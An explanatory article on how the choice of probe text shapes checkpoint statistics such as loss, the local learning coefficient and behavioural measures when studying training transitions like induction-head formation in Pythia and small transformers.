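# Choosing probe datasets for computing checkpoint statistics of language models

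## Checkpoints, transitions and the data used to measure them

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. It learns to do this through many thousands of small updates to its weights, called training steps, but some skills form within a short stretch of training. To find these stretches, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. They then compute the same quantity for each checkpoint and look for places where it changes quickly. This quantity, called a checkpoint statistic, may be a loss, a test score or a more abstract measure of complexity.

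Almost every checkpoint statistic depends on a probe set, the text that the researcher runs through the model. It is a matched probe if it comes from the pretraining mixture, the blend of sources the model trains on, and a mismatched probe otherwise. If a new skill doesn't change the model's predictions on the probe set, a statistic computed from those predictions won't show it, however suddenly the skill formed.

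### Next-token loss

Models process text as tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of 1/2 costs 0.69 nats, a probability of 1/10 costs 2.30, and certainty in the right token costs nothing. The loss on a probe set is the average over all positions in all its texts:

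$$\ell_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log p_w\left(t^i_{k+1} \mid t^i_1,\ldots,t^i_k\right)$$

Here *w* stands for the model's weights, *n* for the number of texts, *K* for the number of tokens in each, and $t^i_k$ for the *k*-th token of text *i*.

Average loss on a probe set can hide a large change in what a model has learned. For example, two checkpoints of one model might differ only in that the later one has learned to copy. When a pair of tokens has already appeared in a text and its first token comes up again, the earlier checkpoint gives the second token a probability of 1/16 and the later one gives it 1/2. The two checkpoints have the same loss on a probe set of headlines in which nothing repeats. On a probe set made up only of such repeats, the loss drops from 2.77 nats to 0.69. On prose in which one token in a hundred completes a repeated pair, the average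 loss falls by about 0.02 nats, which a researcher could easily mistake for ordinary slow progress.

Real checkpoints behave similarly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) compares predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after a sudden change early in training. The later model predicted the last token of "The Dursleys", which recurs in the passage, much better. It predicted the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" less well, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before. Averaging over the paragraph partly cancels these gains and losses.

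Test scores can also miss a model's improvement when the questions are too hard. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 training runs of small language models. Accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions, SciQ and ARC (Easy), rose most after about step 1,000, but the same models did no better than random guessing on the harder ARC (Challenge).

### Transitions and induction heads

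A transition is a change in what the model computes that is fast compared with the training around it. It appears in a statistic as a jump, bend, peak or change of sign. The best-studied example involves one kind of attention head.

Most current language models are transformers, networks built from layers that each contain several attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then moves information from them to the current position in proportion to those weights. An induction head completes repeated pairs. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A occurs again, the head raises the probability of B. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The induction head can then give a high weight to the position right after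 the earlier A, which holds B, and copy B into the prediction.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction that comes from having more preceding text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, it rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models cannot form induction heads, which require a pair of heads in different layers, and they showed neither the rise nor the bump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models too. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost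 all in-context learning, but for large models the evidence that induction heads cause it is only correlational.

More recent theory has begun to explain when induction heads emerge. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified version of the copying task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the text's length.

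This transition is unusual in being visible on the ordinary loss curve. The curve averages over many thousands of tokens, and Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of a skill such as arithmetic would be microscopic on it. Finding most transitions therefore requires a more selective probe set or a different statistic.

### The local learning coefficient

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) derives one such statistic, the local learning coefficient (LLC), from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Neural networks are such models. If a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by a second, weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 1 and 6, since only the product matters. Large networks have many such equivalent settings,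 and a weight that affects nothing downstream can take any value.

The LLC measures how much freedom there is around a given checkpoint $w^*$. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the loss at $w^*$ by at most ε. When $w^*$ is a local minimum, this volume shrinks roughly as a power of ε as the tolerance ε goes to zero (in some cases there is also a logarithmic factor):

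$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the LLC, and *c* is a constant. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that are twice as accurate. The higher the LLC, the fewer small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, and the more complex the model is considered.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives exact values of the local learning coefficient (LLC) for some simple losses. A weight contributes 1/2 if the loss depends on it quadratically, 1/4 if the loss depends on its fourth power, and nothing if it is unused. The loss $w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2$ therefore has an LLC of 3/2 at the origin, while $w_1^2+w_2^4+w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1. Steepness does not affect the LLC, so replacing $w_1^2$ with $100w_1^2$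 changes neither value.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists distinguishing models with similar training losses as one use of the local learning coefficient (LLC). Lau and colleagues had shown this for an image classifier, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum. Most of the training losses fell to zero, but the LLC still differed between runs, and lower values were associated with higher test accuracy.

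Singular learning theory also gives a reason to expect the LLC to change during a transition. A Bayesian learner that has seen *n* examples prefers, approximately, the region of weight space with the lowest value of $n\ell + \lambda\log n$, where ℓ is the region's loss and λ is its LLC. If a simple solution has loss 3.00 and LLC 20, and a complex one has loss 2.99 and LLC 40, the learner prefers the simple solution until about 20,000 examples and the complex one after that. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues use the argument as motivation rather than proof.

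#### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the weights at random, in ways that a local posterior makes likely, and record how much the loss rises. The local posterior is a probability distribution over weights near the checkpoint:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

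The first term favours weights with low loss. In it, *n* is the number of examples and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the loss counts. The second term penalises distance from the checkpoint, with a strength γ that the researcher picks. The estimate is then

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\,\ell_n(w) - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over samples from the local posterior. In words: take the average loss of the perturbed models, subtract the loss of the checkpoint itself, and multiply by *nβ*. The theory recommends β = 1/log *n*. Hoogland and colleagues set *nβ* to *m*/log *m* instead, with *m* = 100 the number of texts in a batch, which comes to 21.7.

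Say that a checkpoint has a loss of 3.2 nats and that three samples from its local posterior have losses of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. The average is 4.1, the rise is 0.9, and the estimated LLC is 21.7 × 0.9, or about 19.5. (These losses are invented, and a real estimate uses far more samples.)

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added. Starting at $w^*$, each step changes the weights by

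$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\left(-n\beta\,\nabla\ell_m(w) + \gamma(w^*-w)\right) + \text{noise}$$

where η is the step size, $\nabla\ell_m(w)$ is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of *m* texts, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η. The gradient pushes towards low loss, the γ term pulls back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps the weights wandering. For each checkpoint of their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 such chains of 200 steps. They reused the same batches and the same random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the resulting curve smoother.

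This procedure uses text in two ways. The text provides the gradients that guide SGLD, and so determines which weight changes count as likely, and it provides the loss that the researcher averages over the samples. Suppose some weights matter only for computer code. If the text contains no code, SGLD can move these weights with only the γ term restraining them, and the average loss does not rise, so the weights add nothing to the estimate. But if the researcher drew the samples using prose and then averaged the loss on code, the same movements would raise the average sharply.

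SGLD sampling and the loss average ordinarily use the same text, since Lau and colleagues compute the average from the batch losses of the SGLD steps. The data-refined LLC in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) changes the text for both. Susceptibilities instead measure how the average of a fixed observable responds to a slight shift in the data distribution.

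LLC estimates should be treated with some caution, because the LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss and a checkpoint from the middle of training is seldom at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable values when γ was large enough, but they regard the reason as an open theoretical problem. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the absolute values are accurate in transformers, and instead rely on which of two estimates is larger. There is also no general guarantee that SGLD converges in networks with this much freedom in their weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, for which exact LLCs are known. The samplers recovered meaningful local information, and a variant of SGLD that rescales the steps for each weight performed best. Overall, the shape of an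 LLC curve is more trustworthy than its absolute values.

### Two families of models and their training data

Two groups of models recur in the work on probe sets, and both were trained on text from the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of mostly English text from 22 sources (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, *The Pile*, 2021). Filtered web pages make up 18.1% of it by weight, biomedical papers from PubMed Central 14.4%, the Books3 collection 12.1% and code from GitHub 7.6%, with smaller shares for sources such as court opinions, patents, film subtitles and emails. Gao and colleagues set aside two random samples of 0.1% each, one for validation and one for testing.

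In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the Pythia models for research of this kind. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all of them saw the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. A second set of models trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 runs, with nine new random seeds for each size from 14 to 410 million parameters, which provide about 7,000 more checkpoints.

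The spacing of checkpoints limits which changes researchers can detect. A Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400. Only one public Pythia checkpoint falls inside that window. Slower changes are easier to detect. For example, Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on test items whose terms were frequent in the training data. Earlier checkpoints did not show this correlation, and smaller models mostly lacked it throughout training.

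Hoogland and colleagues trained a much smaller transformer for their stage analysis. It is an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each, 3.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used those from every hundredth step for most of the analysis.

The small transformer was trained on text from a subset of the Pile, selected by a method that picks out passages resembling Wikipedia and books. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. According to the *Dataset Card for DSIR-filtered-pile-50M*, 98.4 million of the 102.4 million selected passages still come from other sources, and the method seems to favour formal writing from the web. A probe dataset drawn at random from the full Pile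 therefore matches Pythia's training data but not the small transformer's.

### The five stages and the text behind them

Hoogland and colleagues divided the small model's training into stages at the plateaus of its LLC curve, the points where the smoothed curve is momentarily level. They then looked for changes in the model that accompanied each stage.

| Stage | Steps | What the model learns | Evidence |
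|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which (bigrams) | Predictions come within 0.3 nats of the best possible from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position in the text | Loss on common sequences falls; removing position information begins to hurt |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | Two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the preceding token |
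| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | Two second-layer heads begin to match repeated tokens; in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | – |

The boundaries between stages are less sharp than the table suggests. The heads that later form the induction mechanism begin to work together in LM2, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably change. The LLC falls during LM3, so by this measure the model becomes simpler while it acquires new mechanisms. Hoogland and colleagues have no full explanation for this. The small vocabulary may also make the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent, because individual token pairs are more frequent when there are fewer tokens. However, the first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds.

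Different text lies behind the boundaries and behind their interpretation. For the LLC curve, Hoogland and colleagues used one million lines of the same filtered subset, taken from just after the ten million lines reserved for training. This is a matched probe set of text new to the model. The behavioural measures came from several places:

- For the bigram score they counted token pairs in the training data and compared the model's predictions with those counts at 5,000 fixed positions.
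- The score for longer sequences compares the loss on 1,000 common sequences, which they derived from the vocabulary of the older model GPT-2, with the loss at the same position in ordinary validation text.
- They measured in-context learning on 100,000 lines of validation text, as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

The tests used to identify the two kinds of head each ran on 10,000 sequences of random tokens rather than natural text. In the test for induction heads, every sequence contained a deliberately repeated token.

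The LLC curve required no prior idea of what the model might be learning, but it weights every pattern by how much it matters on formal, book-like text. The other measures are sensitive to small changes in skills that earlier work on transformers had already described. LM5 covers 33,000 of the 50,000 steps, and the lack of findings there depends on both the text used for the LLC and the skills chosen for the other measures. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that LM5 may contain changes that their measures do not capture or that are too small to show in the LLC. In three of the five runs, the LLC curve divided LM5 further, but the estimates are noisy that late in training, and they drew no conclusion from the division.

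## Ordinary text: training, held-out and out-of-distribution probes

The simplest probe set is ordinary text, such as web pages, books, articles or code not written to test a particular skill. A researcher can use it without first guessing what the model might be learning. However, the loss curve depends on the text's source and on whether the model has already trained on it.

| Probe text | Relation to training | What the loss measures | Main risk |
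|---|---|---|---|
| Seen text | In the training data, already used | Fit to the pretraining mixture, plus memorisation | A researcher mistakes memorisation for a new skill |
| Upcoming text | In the training data, not yet used | Fit to the mixture | It becomes seen text partway through training |
| Held-out text | From the same mixture, but reserved for testing | Fit to the mixture | The training data contains near-copies |
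| Outside text | From another source | Transfer to other text | The training data contains copies, or the text differs in style or date |

Seen, upcoming and held-out text are matched probes, while outside text is mismatched. If the training data is in random order, upcoming and held-out text are samples from the same distribution, so a model's average loss should be about the same on both. Its loss on seen text differs only because of what the model has retained from that text.

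### Memorisation

Most language models go through their training data about once, and they retain little of any single text. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured how much. They define memorisation as the difference between how well a model predicts a text and how well it would have predicted that text without training on it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the training, so they estimate it from held-out text. For texts used at step *g* and a checkpoint at step *c*, the estimate is

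$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \left(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\right)-\left(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

Here $\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log-probability that checkpoint *c* gives to the texts from step *g*, and ∞ stands for held-out text. The formula takes the improvement on the training texts since just before the model trained on them and subtracts the improvement on held-out text over the same period.

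Suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −3.00 to −2.90 on the training texts and from −3.05 to −2.98 on held-out texts. The estimated memorisation is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03. Comparing only the later values would give a higher estimate, 0.08, because the training texts were slightly easier from the start.

Lesci and colleagues applied this method to Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile, with about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out ones. The models memorised texts most strongly early in training, when the learning rate was high, but later forgot many of them. At the end of the first pass through the data, around step 95,000, memorisation was strongest for the most recent texts and no longer statistically significant for many other groups. Larger models retained more, and the 70-million-parameter model retained nothing measurable beyond the initial effect.

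Other work confirms that seen and held-out text are hard to tell apart. Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a model was trained on a given text. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the usual methods did barely better than chance at separating Pile training text from Pile test text, for Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that this is because models memorize little from a single pass over a huge dataset, and because held-out text shares many phrases with the training data.

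For most checkpoint statistics, it matters little whether a random sample of the Pile comes from data the model has already trained on, data it will train on later, or held-out data. A sample from a single training batch is riskier because the model's loss on it can drop when the model trains on that batch, and a researcher could mistake the drop for a transition.

Memorisation also matters more for texts that a researcher selects because the model can recite them. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied sequences for which the finished Pythia-1B model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They compared these with control sequences that the model could not reproduce in this way. The loss separated from the controls' by step 256 for sequences with more than five copies in the training data,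 and by step 1,000 for sequences with at most five. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much memorisation happens very early.

By step 1,000 Pythia has gone through only 0.7% of its training, so a sequence with five copies at random positions has about a 3% chance of having appeared. Most of the early gap for the rarer sequences therefore probably arises because these sequences are easier to predict, or because similar text appeared elsewhere. Lesci and colleagues' method would remove this kind of gap, since it subtracts the model's performance just before it trained on the text.

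The difference between seen and held-out text is much clearer when a model makes repeated passes over the same data. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss began to rise, which normally indicates overfitting, but its scores on multiple-choice questions kept improving. These scores depend only on whether the right answer has a lower loss than the wrong ones, and the gap between those losses continued to widen. A rise in held-out loss can therefore reflect a real change in the model without meaning that the model has become less capable.

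### Contamination of outside text

Text from another dataset measures transfer only if the training data doesn't contain it. Web collections overlap and websites copy one another, so the other dataset may still share texts with the training data. If the probe includes any of these shared texts, its loss measures a mixture of transfer, fit and memorisation.

One precaution is to use text written after the training data was collected, but this introduces a difference in date. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a common comparison for Pythia between Wikipedia articles from the training data and articles written after 2023. A difference in loss could come from memorisation or from new names and events in the newer articles. As a control, the paper also compares the newer articles with Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation set, neither of which Pythia trained on. *Excess Separability*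 concludes from several such studies that most of the reported success of membership inference came from how researchers had built the two sets.

The same problem can affect studies of training. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) follows the open language model OLMoE on mathematics, code, commonsense and science, with separate training and validation samples for each. The mathematics training sample consists of web pages, while the validation sample comes from a collection of competition problems. A gap between the two losses could therefore reflect the difference in source as much as memorisation.

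### Loss curves from different sources

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) scored models on three sources: about 704,000 tokens of Wikipedia, 417,000 tokens of the web collection C4 and 1.09 million tokens of code from the Pile's GitHub section. Pythia was trained on the Pile, so the code is a matched probe for it and may include text from its training data. The Wikipedia text comes from a 2023 snapshot, but older articles in it may also be in the Pile.

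The loss fell during training on all three sources. However, Yan and colleagues plotted these curves from only six checkpoints, at steps 0, 16, 128, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads in Pythia would be expected to start and finish forming between two consecutive checkpoints.

The sources differed more when Yan and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. They tested how closely the loss follows a power law, which is a straight line when both loss and size are on logarithmic scales. The measure is R², the share of the variation that the line explains:

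| Models | Wikipedia | C4 | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

For OpenAI's GPT-2 models, size predicts the loss well on prose and hardly at all on code. Yan and colleagues also isolated a part of the loss that depends only on how highly the model ranks the correct token. For GPT-2 on code, this part followed a power law, with an R² of 0.93. The irregularity therefore came from how much probability the models gave to tokens rather than how they ranked them. Each family has only a few sizes, so a single unusual model can change R² considerably. The results compare finished models, so they don't show that a transition during training would appear on one source and not another.

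In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) used outside text alone. They scored eight Pythia models at 13 checkpoints on 4,800 documents, about 2 million tokens, from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages. They call this text held-out because FineWeb is not Pythia's training corpus, although both contain web pages and may overlap. For each model they fitted the curve

$$L = \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + L_{\text{sat}}$$

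where τ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far and $L_{\text{sat}}$ is the loss that the model would approach with unlimited training. The fit was good, and when they let the exponent vary for four of the models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37.

This smooth curve is weak evidence against transitions because Liu and Gore left out the first one or two checkpoints of each model, and at most one of the others falls in the expected induction window. Scoring Pythia on one source also can't show whether the exponent would be the same on code or scientific papers, though they argue that it doesn't depend on the details of the data.

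Separate loss curves for each domain would be a more direct test. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) plots the training loss for web text, mathematics and code beside the overall loss, and repeats this for models trained without some of the data. However, it uses these curves to compare data mixtures, not to look for transitions.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives a clearer example of a change tied to one domain. Models with 101 to 539 million parameters were trained on a mixture that included a limited pool of German, French, Swahili or mathematical text. The loss on held-out text from that domain eventually rose when the pool was small and had a high weight in the mixture, but fell throughout when the pool was large. A probe set of general English would probably not show this rise. The rise is overfitting from repeating the same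 data too often, though, rather than a new skill that appears in only one domain.

### Sudden changes in single tokens

An average loss can also be smooth because changes in the loss on individual tokens cancel out. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed 1 million tokens through five training runs of a transformer with 124 million parameters. They trained on 5.1 billion tokens from OSCAR, a collection of web text, and took the 1 million tokens from held-out OSCAR text, ten from each of 100,000 sequences. They computed the loss on each one at 222 checkpoints.

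The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often jumped or dropped. For some tokens, the loss rose suddenly and later recovered. A token's loss curve was usually similar across runs. Its curve in a second run was typically closer to its curve in the first than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were.

Held-out text is important to this result because each model went through its training data more than six times, seeing about 33 billion tokens in total, and jumps on seen text could have come from memorisation. Each run also had its own random starting weights and training data order, so a jump that recurs across runs is unlikely to come from the particular texts in one batch. Chang and colleagues suggest that some predictions can improve only after the model has learned something else.

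They also found that, overall, the models' predictions came to resemble word frequencies first, then the probabilities of word pairs, and then those of sequences of three, four and five words.

### Behavioural phases in 1,418 checkpoints

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested whether this order holds more generally. They scored 1,418 checkpoints from three groups of models:

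- Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including the extra random seeds, trained on the Pile.
- Reproductions of GPT-2 in two sizes, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.
- 18 small models of their own, also trained on OpenWebText. Six are transformers, six use the Mamba architecture and six use RWKV, a modern recurrent network.

Their probe set is text from FineWeb, which is outside the training corpora. They chose English sentences with more than five words and no capitalised word after the first, and removed any that a classifier rated as likely to be toxic. In each sentence they picked one word at random, from the fifth onwards, which had to be a single token for every model, and recorded the model's log-probability for it. To avoid contamination, they searched both training corpora and removed any sentence that appeared in either, whether in full or cut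 off after the chosen word. This left 77,999 words for the main analysis and 39,474 for checking it.

Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from three simple properties of the word. One is its frequency. Another is its 5-gram probability, meaning how often it follows the four words before it. If "a cup of hot" appears 1,000 times in the corpus and "tea" comes next 300 times, the 5-gram probability of "tea" is 0.3. (When the full sequence never appears, the calculation uses a shorter one, with a penalty.) The last property is how similar the word's meaning is to that of the preceding words, as measured by standard word vectors. For each checkpoint they fitted

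$$\log p_{\text{model}} = b_1\log p_{\text{frequency}} + b_5\log p_{\text{5-gram}} + b_s\,\text{similarity} + \text{error}$$

after putting all the variables on the same scale. The coefficients measure how strongly the model's predictions follow each property when the other two are held fixed.

The coefficients change in three phases:

1. The frequency coefficient rises steeply from about zero, and the similarity coefficient rises with it. The 5-gram coefficient falls slightly below zero.
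2. The frequency coefficient falls, and the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply.
3. All the coefficients change more slowly and begin to level off.

The three properties explain the most variance in the models' predictions when the frequency coefficient peaks, while the model is still predicting largely from how common each word is. At that point they explain 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The explained share then drops quickly but stays at 50% or more, even in the largest models.

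All the models went through the same phases. The 18 small models trained on the same data in the same order for each seed, and from step 80 onwards their log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures. This is strong evidence that the phases don't depend on attention heads, but only for small models, since the Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens.

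Model size affected how far the coefficients moved, with larger models coming to rely less on frequency and more on 5-grams. Size had no consistent effect on when they entered the phases. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 model entered them later than the smaller one.

The training corpus also seemed to affect timing. Models trained on OpenWebText generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, although each of their steps covered only a quarter as many tokens. The probe set may be part of the reason, because FineWeb sentences are web prose, like OpenWebText, whereas Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, also contains code, patents and biomedical papers. The two groups also differ in other training settings, so separating these explanations would require a second probe set, such as scientific text. Counting words in the other corpus instead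 of the model's own made little difference.

### What the sentences leave out

The three coefficients stop changing much in the third phase, but the models may still be learning things that these properties don't capture. The share of variance explained falls furthest in the largest Pythia models. Michaelov and colleagues note that these models also begin to outperform smaller ones on standard tests during this phase, and suggest that they are using more complex cues. The analysis cannot identify those cues, which would appear only in the error term.

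The choice of sentences also limits which other changes the probe set can detect. Each model's input is a single sentence up to the chosen word, so the probe set can't measure whether the model has learned to use earlier paragraphs. It also measures induction heads poorly, because few single sentences contain the repeated token pairs that these heads complete. The target is always a whole word, so the probe set doesn't measure progress on word endings, punctuation or code. The contamination check is sensible for measuring transfer, but it also removes the text needed to detect memorisation.

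The ban on capital letters removes nearly all names, and at least one striking change in Pythia concerns names. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave models unfinished sentences that mention one name twice and another once. In one, Mary and John visit a store and John hands a drink to somebody, so the natural next word is "Mary". At step 2,000, Pythia-160M ranked the right name above the repeated one in only 32% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. It later reached nearly 100%. The same dip appeared in nine other runs of this size. Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to attention heads that copy the repeated name and become active before the head that suppresses that name.

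The model's loss on a fixed sample of the Pile fell at every checkpoint tested, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Michaelov and colleagues had scored the same model at step 2,000, but only on its predictions of lower-case words.

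## Tests built for known skills: grammar and copying

Dahiya and Blondin could see the dip at step 2,000 because each of their sentences requires a choice between two names. Their sentences form a diagnostic set, which is a probe set whose score depends on one skill. A diagnostic set is a mismatched probe, but it concentrates on a skill that ordinary text requires only occasionally. Work on checkpoints often uses pairs of sentences to test grammar and repeated strings of random tokens to test copying.

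### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical point. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 English minimal pairs, divided into 67 sub-tests, called paradigms, of 1,000 pairs each. They cover 12 areas of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement. One pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

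The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The opening words "The cats" contribute equally to both sentences and cancel, which leaves a margin of

$$\log\frac{p(\text{annoy}\mid\text{The cats})}{p(\text{annoys}\mid\text{The cats})}+\log\frac{p(\text{Tim}\mid\text{The cats annoy})}{p(\text{Tim}\mid\text{The cats annoys})}$$

Suppose a model gives "annoy" a probability of 0.0004 and "annoys" 0.0001, and then gives "Tim" 0.002 after "annoy" and 0.003 after "annoys". The margin is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98 nats, and the model passes. (The example treats each word as one token and ignores the full stop.) The second term comes from "Tim" and has little to do with agreement, but it can reverse the result. If "Tim" had a probability of 0.01 after "annoys", the margin would be −0.22 and the model would fail, even though it gives the right verb a higher probability.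 Warstadt and colleagues also tried comparing only the probability of the word that determines whether the sentence is grammatical. The average results were similar, but one older model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on agreement in the whole-sentence comparison.

Warstadt and colleagues generated the sentences from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Some sentences are implausible, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but the other sentence in the pair is then equally implausible. Twenty people judged five pairs from each paradigm, and the majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time. A model that predicts each word from only the previous four scored 61.2%, so a language model can score about 11 points above chance using short word sequences alone.

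### BLiMP accuracy during training

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, scored 18 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models on BLiMP. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Step | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.1 | 48.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 58.3 |
| 64 | 58.4 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
| 128 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| 256 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 55.8 |
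| 512 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| 1,000 | 60.9 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| 2,000 | 68.2 | 71.6 | 69.6 |
| 4,000 | 72.0 | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| 143,000 | 71.8 | 74.4 | 80.5 |

Pythia-160M's accuracy on BLiMP stays near chance through step 128, apart from a dip at step 64. It then climbs to 65% at step 1,000 and 72% at step 2,000, and stays between 74% and 77% from step 4,000 onwards, which is 97% of training. Loss on held-out text improves earlier, having already fallen from 11.0 nats to 8.2 by step 128. The model passes 61%, the accuracy achievable using only short word sequences, between steps 512 and 1,000, so the first part of the climb may not reflect much grammar.

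The early accuracies vary more than their error bars suggest. The 95% confidence intervals are about two points either side, which implies a sample of about 2,000 pairs, but Pythia-410M scores 55% after a single step. Its accuracy is the same after eight steps as after 512, and it can hardly have learned grammar that quickly. Pairs in one paradigm share a template, so an arbitrary preference for one word can make the model right or wrong on many of them at once. Several untrained models with different random seeds would give a better baseline than the theoretical 50%.

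Accuracy follows a similar course in Chinese. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) covers 705 checkpoints from models of five sizes with three seeds each. For most areas of grammar, accuracy barely improved over the first 100 million tokens, then rose steeply and began to level off at around 1 billion.

### Repeated sequences

The standard test for induction uses text with no other structure to exploit. A researcher draws a string of random tokens, say 50, and gives it to the model twice in a row. The first copy is unpredictable. In the second copy, a model that can complete repeated pairs can predict every token after the first. The score is the loss on the second copy minus the loss on the first:

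$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{k=2}^{L}\left(\ell_{L+k}-\ell_k\right)$$

where *L* is the length of the string and $\ell_k$ is the loss on the *k*-th token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, no model can average less than log 50,000 = 10.8 nats on the first copy. A model that ignores the repetition has a score of about zero. One that copies well might have a loss of 0.5 on the second copy, for a score of −10.3. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses sequences of this kind to study influence between tokens.

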